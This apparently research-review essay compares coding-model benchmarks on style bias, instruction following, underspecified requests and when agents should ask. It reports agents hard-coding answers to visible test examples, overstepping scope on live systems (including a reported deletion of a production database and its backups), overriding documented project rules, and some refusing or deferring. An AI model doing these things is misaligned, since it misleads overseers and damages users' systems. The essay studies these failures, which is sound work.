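A model's style is still visible when its name is hidden. Dunlap and colleagues examined this in *VibeCheck* (2024), using votes from general conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4. A language model proposed traits that distinguished the two, such as friendliness or humour, and a panel of models scored the answers for each trait. The traits identified which model had written an answer with 80 per cent accuracy. They predicted the human vote with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

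The first figure weakens the claim that the comparisons are blind, because regular users might recognise a favourite model from its habits. The second figure is modest, since tone and detail helped predict votes in those conversations but left most of the variation unexplained. Those votes were also not specifically about code.

For coding answers there is a more direct measure. Arena offers "style control", which adds the length and formatting of the two answers to the rating formula. The program estimates how strongly these features go with winning votes and removes that part from each model's rating. Zhong and colleagues list the ratings from Arena's coding section on 18 September 2025 both ways:

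| Model | Without style control | With style control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1468 | 1470 | +2 |
| GPT-5 | 1440 | 1467 | +27 |
| Grok 4 | 1431 | 1440 | +9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1430 | 1481 | +51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1407 | 1460 | +53 |

Only rating differences between models matter, because the whole scale can shift. Before the correction for length and formatting, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus by 38 points, equivalent to winning 55 per cent of votes between the two. After it, Opus led by 11 points and had moved from fifth place to first among the 30 models with ratings in the paper. All six Claude models gained between 51 and 85 points, while the average gain was 41 and no Gemini model gained more than 16. Claude's answers at that time seem to have had less of the length and formatting that accompany winning votes.

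Style control can correct too much. An answer may be longer because it explains an assumption or warns about an irreversible step, and users may like it for that reason. Style control also doesn't correct for agreeableness. Given two answers of the same length and layout, one might cheerfully add payment retries as requested, while the other points out that the first payment has usually gone through. A voter who doesn't know the system well could easily prefer the cheerful one.

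Some rankings that mention human preference contain no human votes. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024), for example, introduced a benchmark of 397 coding problems with GPT-4o as the judge. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges choose their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans do.

Since July 2026, Arena has used automatic scores, called AutoEval, while it waits for votes on a new model to accumulate. The scores come from reward models trained on millions of earlier user preferences. If past voters favoured long answers, the reward models may favour them too, and this bias would affect the scores of models that few people have tried.

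### Do voters reward instruction following?

Zhong and colleagues asked which measurable qualities of a coding model correlate with its rating. They first posted the study as *Vibe Checker* in October 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They suspected that benchmarks miss much of what users like because they check only functional correctness, while users also care whether the model did the job the way they asked.

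The researchers began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a style checker for Python code, and reduced them to 30 instructions that a computer can verify. One limits lines to 79 characters, another allows at most two branches in a function, and a third requires documentation in a particular format. They discarded any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90 per cent of the time with no drop in the number of tests it passed, so low scores are partly a result of this selection.

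Claude 4 Opus then chose five suitable instructions for each of 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. The researchers tested 31 models in two ways. In the single-turn version, the model received the task and all five instructions together. In the multi-turn version, it first solved the task, then received the instructions one at a time and revised its code after each.

The added instructions made the code less likely to work, although none of them asked for different behaviour. With all five in one prompt, the share of tasks whose code passed the tests fell by an average of 5.85 per cent on everyday tasks and 6.61 per cent on contest problems. These are relative falls, so a model that had passed 50 per cent of the everyday tasks would drop to about 47. When the instructions came one at a time, the average fall on everyday tasks was 9.31 per cent. Claude 4 Opus was one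 exception, passing slightly more everyday tasks with all five instructions in one prompt than with none.

In the single-turn version, even the best models followed all five instructions in less than half of tasks. Claude 4 Opus did best on everyday tasks, at 46.75 per cent, and GPT-5 did best on contest problems, at 40.95 per cent. Opus followed 85.6 per cent of the individual instructions on everyday tasks. If its failures were independent, it would follow all five in $0.856^5$, or 46 per cent, of tasks, which is very close to its actual result. Users will notice a broken instruction, and a model that follows each one quite reliably can still break at least one in most tasks.

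Giving the instructions one at a time raised GPT-5's score to 48.51 per cent on everyday tasks and 50.14 per cent on contest problems. This multi-turn version generally improved compliance, but the code worked less often. Models followed the first instruction best when they received a list, and the latest one best when instructions arrived in separate messages. Users who correct an agent step by step may therefore find that it follows the newest correction but neglects an older one.

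Models with almost the same overall score also had different weaknesses. On everyday tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 79.5 per cent of instructions and Kimi K2 followed 79.1 per cent. But Gemini followed only 52 per cent of instructions about documentation, compared with 78 per cent for Kimi. For instructions about program logic, Gemini followed 84 per cent and Kimi 71 per cent. A team that cares about documentation would find Kimi much better at following instructions.

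To connect these scores with votes, Zhong and colleagues took each model's style-controlled rating from Arena's coding section. They compared it with a mixture of two scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{Func}$$

Func is the share of original tasks solved, and IF is the share of tasks in which the model obeyed a single added instruction. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which counts only Func, to 1, which counts only IF. On everyday tasks, the best weight was 0.4 for Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and 0.7 for Spearman's, which uses only the order of the models.

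Zhong and colleagues plot the coefficients. Applying the standard formulas to the scores and ratings in their appendix gives these approximate values:

| Tasks and measure | Correctness alone | Instruction following alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, Pearson | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Everyday tasks, Spearman | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Contest problems, Pearson | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

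On everyday tasks, high ratings correlate at least as strongly with obeying one simple rule as with writing working code. On contest problems, correctness matters more, and instruction following adds very little. Zhong and colleagues conclude that instruction following is the main difference between advanced models on real-world programming tasks.

These results support a more cautious version of that claim. The everyday comparison includes only 30 models, so a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.85. The difference between 0.66 and 0.70 could easily be chance. The mixture also had to do at least as well as either score alone, because the researchers chose the weight that maximised the correlation and could have chosen 0 or 1. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, including things that voters notice but SWE-IF does not test,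 so general strength could produce much of the correlation.

The test and the votes also come from different requests. Arena's voters did not ask for 79-character lines, so they were not rewarding obedience to that rule. At most, they favoured models that would also have obeyed it. All 30 instructions are explicit, and Ruff checks 27 of them. A model that takes every request literally could score very well on SWE-IF and still leave the old date format on the reports page because nobody had mentioned it.

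## Tests that leave requirements unstated

To test whether models can infer what a request leaves unsaid, researchers take a task whose requirements they know in full and leave most of them out of the request. Each model attempts the task once with the full specification and once with the partial instruction, and the researchers measure the difference:

$$\text{loss} = S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{partial}}$$

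Here $S$ is the success rate. The full version controls for coding skill, because a model that fails with every requirement stated probably couldn't write the code. A model that succeeds with the full version and fails with the short one could write the code but did not work out what to write.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), an early test of this kind, used an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software issues. A simulated user had the complete issue, and the agent could ask for the missing details. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much was left out, with three progressively fuller versions of the request for each of 480 projects, plus a complete specification. Agents did best with the complete specification, and asking questions made up only part of the difference.

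The comparison is fair only if the agent can infer what the request omits. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes coding tests that demand a particular function or file name which neither the task nor the project reveals. An agent can pass such a test only by guessing the name, so failing it is not evidence of bad judgement. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most attempts by the tested models meet it. It also warns that an agent may recognise such a requirement and still skip it, since harnesses often tell agents to make minimal changes. Failing the test therefore shows that the agent did not act on the requirement, though the agent may have noticed it.

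### The payment-retry example

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, TiGanEval, so that the project contains everything the request leaves out. In their example, the request is to retry timed-out payments, but according to the logs, most of those payments have already gone through.

The finished module has to meet at least two requirements. It must complete orders that timed out ($r_1$), and it must charge each order exactly once ($r_2$). Each $r$ is 1 if the work meets the requirement and 0 if it does not, and the outcome is their product:

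$$U = r_1 \times r_2$$

An agent that simply resends the payment gets $1 \times 0 = 0$. It has done what the user wrote, but customers pay twice. The user discovers the missing requirement only by noticing the double charges, then sends a second instruction, and the agent repairs the module.

An agent that treats the instruction as evidence of what the user wants opens the payment records before it writes anything. It finds that the order has already been charged and completes it without a second payment, so $U = 1$ on the first delivery. If the user had written a full specification, it would have included "charge each order exactly once", and the agent would not have needed to infer this from the records.

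Asking the user about the first payments might not have helped. The user doesn't know that those payments went through, and would probably have answered "I don't know".

### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as designing an experiment or data collection. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. The partial instruction covers none of these requirements in 39 per cent of tasks, one requirement in 50 per cent, and two in the rest.

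A group of agents running on Claude Opus 5 drafted each task from a fully specified one. They wrote the complete solution, then deleted every sentence in the project that stated the design, leaving the working code and records of past runs. Human experts checked that an agent could infer each requirement from what remained, and that the evidence supported only one correct behaviour.

Each model worked under three conditions:

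| Condition | Standing instructions to the agent | Request from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Treat the request as the complete specification | Partial |
| Partial | Treat the request as evidence and inspect the project | Partial |
| Full | Same as in the partial condition | States all five requirements |

The partial and full conditions differ only in what the user knows and writes. Only the system prompt changes between the literal and partial conditions, so comparing those two shows how much a model gains from being allowed to infer.

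When the request was partial, the agent could deliver up to four times. After a failed delivery, GPT-5.6-Terra, simulating the user, described a visible consequence such as a double charge and said what needed to change. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, but this has little effect on the results for the first delivery, because the opening request was fixed.

### Equal on full requests, unequal on partial ones

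Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. These are the results, in percentages, for the eight they class as frontier models. Success means meeting all five requirements.

| Model | Success, full | Success, partial, first delivery | Success, partial, up to four deliveries | Requirements met, partial, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 55.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
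| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 41.6 |

Each of the models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points of success on the first delivery when the request gave only partial specifications. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 performed similarly with full specifications, solving 50 and 48 of the 64 tasks. With partial ones, GLM solved 7 on the first delivery and Kimi solved 14. On the 40 software tasks alone, both scored 90 per cent with full specifications, but with partial ones GLM scored 15 per cent and Kimi 30 per cent.

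The gap between 7 and 14 tasks could be luck, but the other measures make that less likely. Kimi met 68.8 per cent of individual requirements on its first delivery and GLM met 58.4 per cent, a gap of about ten points. When Liu and colleagues ran two other models three times each, the standard deviation of this measure was 1.3 points for one and 2.7 for the other. After up to four deliveries, Kimi had solved 38 tasks and GLM 20. These results are about the closest match in a controlled test to the programmer's complaint that two equally capable models differ in how well they understand intent.

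The size of the loss is a poor way to rank models, though. GPT-5.6-Luna lost fewer points than GLM mainly because its success rate was lower to begin with, and it ended at almost zero. Counting a task as a success only when every requirement is met also magnifies small differences. Kimi's share of requirements met fell from 92.2 to 68.8 per cent, a little over one more missed requirement per task, and this lowered its success rate by 53 points. Across the eight models, the share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points.

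The full condition was most useful for interpreting the results of the other four models, which were small open ones. None of them solved any tasks with a partial request, but even the best solved only 15.6 per cent with full specifications, so they failed mostly because they couldn't do the work, rather than because they misunderstood intent.

The full condition isn't a perfect control, because the agent can also use a list of requirements to work out where to look and what to test. Some of the loss may therefore come from poorer exploration of the project. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since an agent that never opens the payment logs fails to do what the user wanted in either case.

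Telling the models to treat the request as evidence of what the user wanted, instead of as the whole specification, raised the share of requirements met on the first delivery by 16 to 34 percentage points. When told to take the request literally, the eight models still met 26 to 50 per cent of requirements, although the requests covered only about 14 per cent on average. Competent code may meet some unstated requirements by accident, or the models may have kept inferring requirements after the prompt told them to stop.

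### How agents missed the evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed episodes from the partial condition and assigned each one a main cause. In 72 of them the agent had mishandled evidence that was available in the project:

| Main cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 |
| A test run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
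| The agent repaired the reported case and left the underlying rule unmet | 11 |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |

In another 24 episodes the agent broke down, for instance by repeating the same call, and in 4 episodes a repair damaged something that had worked. Most of the breakdowns happened with the small models.

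One task shows the differences between models in more detail. An owner, Marek, wants a nightly check that reports changes to the configuration of his company's servers. He mentions that an earlier script raised false alarms when settings came back in a different order. The task has five requirements, and ignoring the order of settings is the only one he states. An agent can learn another from recorded runs in the project, which is that a problem lasting several nights should keep one record instead of producing a new one each night.

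On its first delivery, Kimi-K3 met three of the five requirements, including two unstated ones it worked out from the records. GPT-5.6-Luna met only the stated one at first, then fixed each problem Marek reported and met all five on its fourth delivery, including one he had never mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first, never improved, and twice resubmitted its work unchanged. Given the full specification, Luna met all five at once.

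Feedback often failed because it described a symptom rather than the full requirement. In a task about streaming data, the user reports that a connection stayed open after a response ended, but the requirement also covers responses that fail or that the program abandons halfway. Over all tasks, the frontier models fixed 45 per cent of reported problems by the next delivery and another 15 per cent by the one after. They fixed the remaining 40 per cent in neither, though the same models met 84 per cent of those requirements when the specification stated them. Users who have to report the same fault twice will reasonably feel that the model hasn't understood them.

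Many harnesses offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it edits anything. Liu and colleagues tried one with three models. The share of requirements met rose from 41.6 to 45.9 per cent for Luna but fell from 68.8 to 55.3 for Kimi-K3 and from 66.3 to 55.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Success did not rise for any of them. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

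Liu and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone will not close the gap and that the models have to improve. A test of one simple plan mode is weak evidence for this. Their comparison of the literal and partial conditions shows that changing the system prompt can make a large difference, though the models still do much worse than with full specifications.

### How often real requests are incomplete

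These tasks matter mainly if real users write incomplete requests. To check, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 real sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, averaging about 17 user messages each. Human annotators judged that 56 per cent of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. They thought an agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

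The second figure counts requirements that an agent could have inferred from everything earlier in the session, including errors that had already appeared. Some of that evidence did not exist when the user sent the first message, so the figure may overstate what an agent could have inferred at that point. Even with that evidence, the user had to supply nearly half of the later requirements.

### Comparisons that include Claude

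Liu and colleagues tested no Claude model, so TiGanEval cannot show whether Claude understands intent better than GPT. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did include one. Its 50 tasks start from vague requests for web applications, such as a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts. The agent never sees the detailed specification of how each part should behave, for example when an item is out of stock.

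The agent builds the site, and a second agent tests it in a browser. A language model playing the user turns the failures into feedback, and the cycle runs for three rounds. As a control, six models built each site in a single round from the detailed specification. The figures below are the percentage of checks passed, weighted by difficulty, for four models in Claude Code.

| Model | Full specification, one round | Vague request, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
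|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8 | 41.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied on the full specification, and Sonnet scored six points higher in the first vague round. Sonnet may have led because it is better at filling gaps, but the lead could also be due to the harness or to chance, since each first-round score has a margin of error of more than seven points. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, GPT-5.4 scored 56.6 in the first round, slightly above Sonnet's score in Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang, Sun and colleagues did not run Sonnet in OpenHands because of the cost.

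Feedback affected scores more than the choice between those two models did. After the third round, all six models scored higher than they did on the full specification. GLM-5 started level with Qwen3.5-Plus and finished more than six points ahead. A user who judges models by their first attempt and one who judges them after two corrections could therefore disagree about which model is better.

Asuka-Bench's vague requests, unlike TiGanEval's, come without an existing project, so the agent starts with no information about, for example, how the product list should load. Some first-round failures are just guesses that differed from the hidden specification.

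Two other benchmarks cover newer Claude models. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs and let each agent question a simulated client before starting. One copy of the agent then built the software while another answered questions about what the client wanted, so understanding the requirements was measured separately from implementing them. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent on the questions and completed 67 per cent of the jobs, compared with 84.3 and 60 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 84.0 and 63 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so none of the three is clearly better. The scores also depend on how well each agent questioned the client.

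Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents incomplete instructions, like those programmers actually write, for work on existing projects and checks whether the code fits the project's conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 leads its table, with 57.9 per cent on the basic measure and 34.7 per cent on one that also considers "taste". But the leaderboard has no results for the same tasks with full specifications, so Fable's lead could come from better coding, better inference of unstated requirements, or both.

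### When the examples replace the requirement

A full specification does not guarantee that an agent will build what it describes. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For the 20 tasks that involved creating or extending an agent, the coding agent received a complete written requirement and two worked examples. The researchers then tested the agent it built on six hidden cases, which included conditions that were stated in the requirement but not shown in the examples.

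Five models ran in the Codex harness. Scores for creating and extending agents run from 0 to 100. The last column covers improving an existing agent. It shows the percentage of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the model closed, and a negative figure means the model made the agent worse.

| Model | Creating | Extending | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | -4.0 |
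| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | -7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

In eleven of the creation attempts, the agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples by the end of development. Those products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one had hard-coded answers to the two examples. These agents seem to have treated the examples as the specification, which is narrower than following instructions literally, since the requirement was written down. Many other products crashed or timed out, so the low scores also reflect engineering failures.

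The examples still helped. In a smaller experiment on translating papers, the average score was 0 without examples and 34.3 with two. Adding two more did not raise it further. A user who supplies examples should probably also say that they are only examples.

AgentSWE's ranking of models is unreliable because scores can vary widely between runs and between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same extension three times under identical conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. On the translation task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex and 42.8 in another harness, OpenCode. A programmer who tries each model once on a big job could easily prefer the wrong one. AgentSWE didn't test any Claude models either, although Claude Code was one of the harnesses.

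### Settling on one reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that models often answer an ambiguous request the same way each time. In one example, the request was for a function that returns the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, but the intended result was the largest whole number.

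Richter and Papadakis sample several programs for one request and run them on the same inputs. If all the programs behave identically, the model has settled on one reading of the request. They call this semantic collapse, and describe it as "detrimental" if that reading is wrong.

The study used 378 short Python tasks in their original form and in three altered versions: ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory. The first four columns give the percentage of single attempts that passed the tests, and the last gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which all ten attempts behaved the same way.

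| Model | Original | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory | Same behaviour ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7 | 44.0 | 39.1 | 12.9 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 11.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.8 | 36.4 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 50.3 |

Detrimental collapse affected 10 to 11 per cent of the original tasks and 23 to 55 per cent of the altered ones, depending on the model and the type of change. Ten attempts can miss rarer readings. If a model gives a different reading with probability $\epsilon$ on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in ten attempts is $(1-\epsilon)^{10}$, or about 5 per cent when $\epsilon$ is 0.26. Some of these models might therefore have produced another reading with more attempts, but few users would ask even ten times.

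A common method for deciding when to ask the user a question is to generate several programs and ask only if they behave differently. Collapse can make this method fail. In simulations with GPT-4.1-mini, the method returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11 to 50 per cent of altered tasks, depending on the task set.

All three models lost between 36 and 39 points on the ambiguous tasks. In TiGanEval, by contrast, models that scored similarly on full specifications scored differently when requirements were left unstated. The two tests used different models and tasks, but one plausible reason for the difference is that a short, isolated request contains little to infer from. In a second set of tasks, where the descriptions included example inputs and outputs, Sonnet 4.5 lost only 5 points.

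Some of the readings that the tests count as wrong are also sensible. Most people would probably expect a search for the largest value in a mixed list to consider decimals. If a model's default reading matches a programmer's habits, the programmer will feel understood every time, even though the model has inferred nothing about them.

### Does inferring more mean overriding the user?

TiGanEval rewards agents for going beyond the request, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to make changes the user doesn't want. The user asked for a retry module, and an agent that decides for itself what the user needs could replace the whole checkout. Someone who has had to undo such work may well prefer a literal model.

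In TiGanEval's tasks, the requirements an agent must infer mostly serve the user's own goal. For example, a shop owner doesn't want to charge customers twice. In another task, the user suggests splitting database text at every comma. This would damage the data because some quoted values contain commas, and an agent can see why from the project. An agent can infer what the user needs and still obey explicit limits. Marek says to leave one shared file alone, and an agent can meet all five requirements without touching it.

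The audit of failed episodes also suggests that overriding is different from inferring. In 25 of the 100 failures, the agent put its own rule above one that the project documented. Those agents were confident but had not read the evidence properly. In 10 others, the agent deferred to a mistaken user even though the records contradicted what the user said. More careful attention to the project would have helped in both kinds of failure.

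TiGanEval can't show that the models that infer the most can safely work unsupervised. It scores five requirements, so an agent that met them all would lose no points for also rewriting neighbouring code, unless the rewrite broke one of them. Its human reviewers also kept only requirements for which the project points to a single answer, and real projects often don't point to one. Suppose the payment logs showed that some timed-out payments had failed. The shop could charge those customers again automatically or email them first, and the logs wouldn't show which the owner prefers. An agent that chose one without mentioning it would be making a business decision for the user.

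## Tests of asking, guessing and staying within the request

When nothing in the project shows what the user prefers, as with the shop's failed payments, the agent has to ask, choose or stop. Such gaps occur even in benchmarks whose writers tried to avoid them. *TestJack* classifies the prompts for 29 of the 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE as underspecified. In two tasks it examines closely, every audited attempt passed the official tests but behaved differently from the reference solution, because each prompt could coherently be read in two ways.

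### When a question is worth the interruption

A reward that scores every wrong result as 0 treats all mistakes alike, but some cost the user far more than others. Let $w$ be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of undoing a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. Guessing costs $w \times L$ on average. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking costs $c$, so the agent should ask when

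$$w \times L > c$$

Suppose the developer with two slow export buttons would lose 5 minutes to a question, and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of picking the wrong button. If undoing the mistake takes 10 minutes, the developer loses 3 minutes on average to a guess, so the agent should go ahead. The agent should ask if the mistake would reach customers and take four hours to put right, because a guess would then lose 72 minutes on average.

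A question helps only if the user can answer it. If a chance $r$ of error remains after the answer, the condition becomes

$$(w - r) \times L > c$$

In TiGanEval's payment task the user didn't know the answer, so $r$ would have equalled $w$ and the question would have been worth nothing.

A model may ask too rarely because it overestimates how likely its guesses are to be right or because it ignores the damage a wrong guess would do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the first problem with a prompt for simulated household tasks. The prompt requires the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. The rule doesn't account for the damage, $L$, so someone would have to lower the threshold by hand for dangerous tasks.

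### UnderSpecBench: vague requests on live systems

Mistakes are especially damaging in operations work, where agents change running systems. In 2026 an agent working on a test environment for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* recounts the incident and introduces UnderSpecBench, which measures how agents handle vague operations requests.

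The benchmark has 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each comes in 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of possible damage. The clearest wording names the exact object, while the vaguest might use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. The files, tools and correct outcome stay the same across a task's 32 wordings, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

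The agents could run commands without asking permission. A program compared the system before and after each run. It counted a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. It counted an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. When an agent had changed nothing, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal, or a deferral, in which the agent only analysed or planned. A human checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

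These are percentages of all runs:

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
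| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |

The three OpenCode rows compare different models in the same harness. Haiku asked in 38 per cent of runs there, and DeepSeek in less than 2 per cent. The two Haiku rows compare the same model in different harnesses, as do the two Codex-5.1-mini rows. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, while Haiku's rate was only six percentage points higher in Claude Code. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness offers an explicit tool for asking. The gap between the two models was 13 points when Haiku ran in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini ran in Codex, but 28 points when both ran in OpenCode.

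The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent for runs that crossed a boundary, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Within OpenCode, the three models overstepped at almost the same rate, in 56 to 58 per cent of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted most often. Haiku was cautious even when the request named the target exactly, acting in only 64 per cent of those runs in OpenCode, compared with 83 per cent for DeepSeek.

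Doubt about the target reduced the share of safe actions most. Across all five combinations, 67.9 per cent of actions were safe when the request named the target exactly, and 8.6 per cent when it was vaguest. Vagueness about the action lowered the share from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents acted on the more dangerous requests almost as often as on the less dangerous ones (64.0 and 65.5 per cent). They seem to have given some weight to $w$ and almost none to $L$. However, only the wording signalled the extra danger, and a real production system might have made them more careful.

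How often agents exceeded the scope of the request also varied with what they were changing. They did so in 14 to 38 per cent of runs on self-contained objects such as branches and build files. The rate was higher for deployment and traffic settings (60 per cent) and infrastructure (77 per cent), because one change there can affect many services.

A safe success on a vague request may be a lucky guess, so a higher rate doesn't always mean better judgement. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models that predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, so their rates may not hold for the newer models.

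### The quality of the questions

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether asking a question would get the agent what it needs, which a run in UnderSpecBench doesn't show. It uses 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each one in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For example, "Return the sum of all even numbers" became a request to "process" a list.

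In ClarEval, a scripted user answers the agent's questions. If a question matches certain keywords, the script supplies the missing detail. Otherwise, it tells the agent to follow standard best practices. The system prompt tells every agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so ClarEval measures how well agents ask much more than whether they would ask unprompted.

| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn of recovery | Key intentions covered |
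|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.49 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.90 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 1.72 | 63% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 75% | 1.68 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.40 | 54% |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.58 | 38% |

GPT5-Coder usually put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type, wait for the answer and only then ask about the sort order. Opus 4.1 recovered details more slowly than GPT5-Coder, but it found nearly as many and covered more of what the user was trying to achieve. Aider and Codex differed by 35 points even though both ran GPT-5, so the harness can matter as much here as the model. Aider's low average turn is misleading because it counts only the details Aider recovered.

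The agents' scores were close on the first reply alone. In Li and colleagues' table, GPT5-Coder led two rivals by less than two points in covering key intentions, although their text puts the lead at 8 to 9 points.

GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the clarified problems and 9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When the chance of a wrong guess ($w$) is about 0.9, nearly any useful question is worth the interruption, so these problems are a weak test of whether an agent can tell when not to ask.

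### Needless questions and missed ones

*Ambig-SWE* tests that more directly. In one experiment, the agent received either a full software issue or GPT-4o's short summary of it, without knowing which. An agent with good judgement would ask questions about the summaries and work on the full issues without asking. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions from the full issue and telling the agent when the issue didn't contain an answer.

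The researchers gave the agents three prompts, ranging from a neutral one saying they could ask if anything was unclear to a strong one saying questions were critical to success. All the models ran in OpenHands. "Needless" is the percentage of full issues on which the model asked, and "missed" is the percentage of summaries on which it didn't.

| Model | Needless, neutral | Missed, neutral | Needless, strong | Missed, strong |
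|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |

Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder are about equally good at fixing fully described issues. Qwen never asked questions, whatever the prompt said, while Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summarized issues but only a minority of the full ones. A prompt that encouraged questions made Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more about both kinds of issue, but made Sonnet 4 more selective. The test covered only the first three turns, so a model that read the code for longer before asking would count as having failed to notice the missing information.

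In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask questions. Sonnet 4 then reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama reached 54 per cent of its own. Sonnet 4 first explored the code for anything it could find out itself, then asked about four questions on average, compared with Qwen's six. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a better guide to how much models can differ than to which one asks well now.

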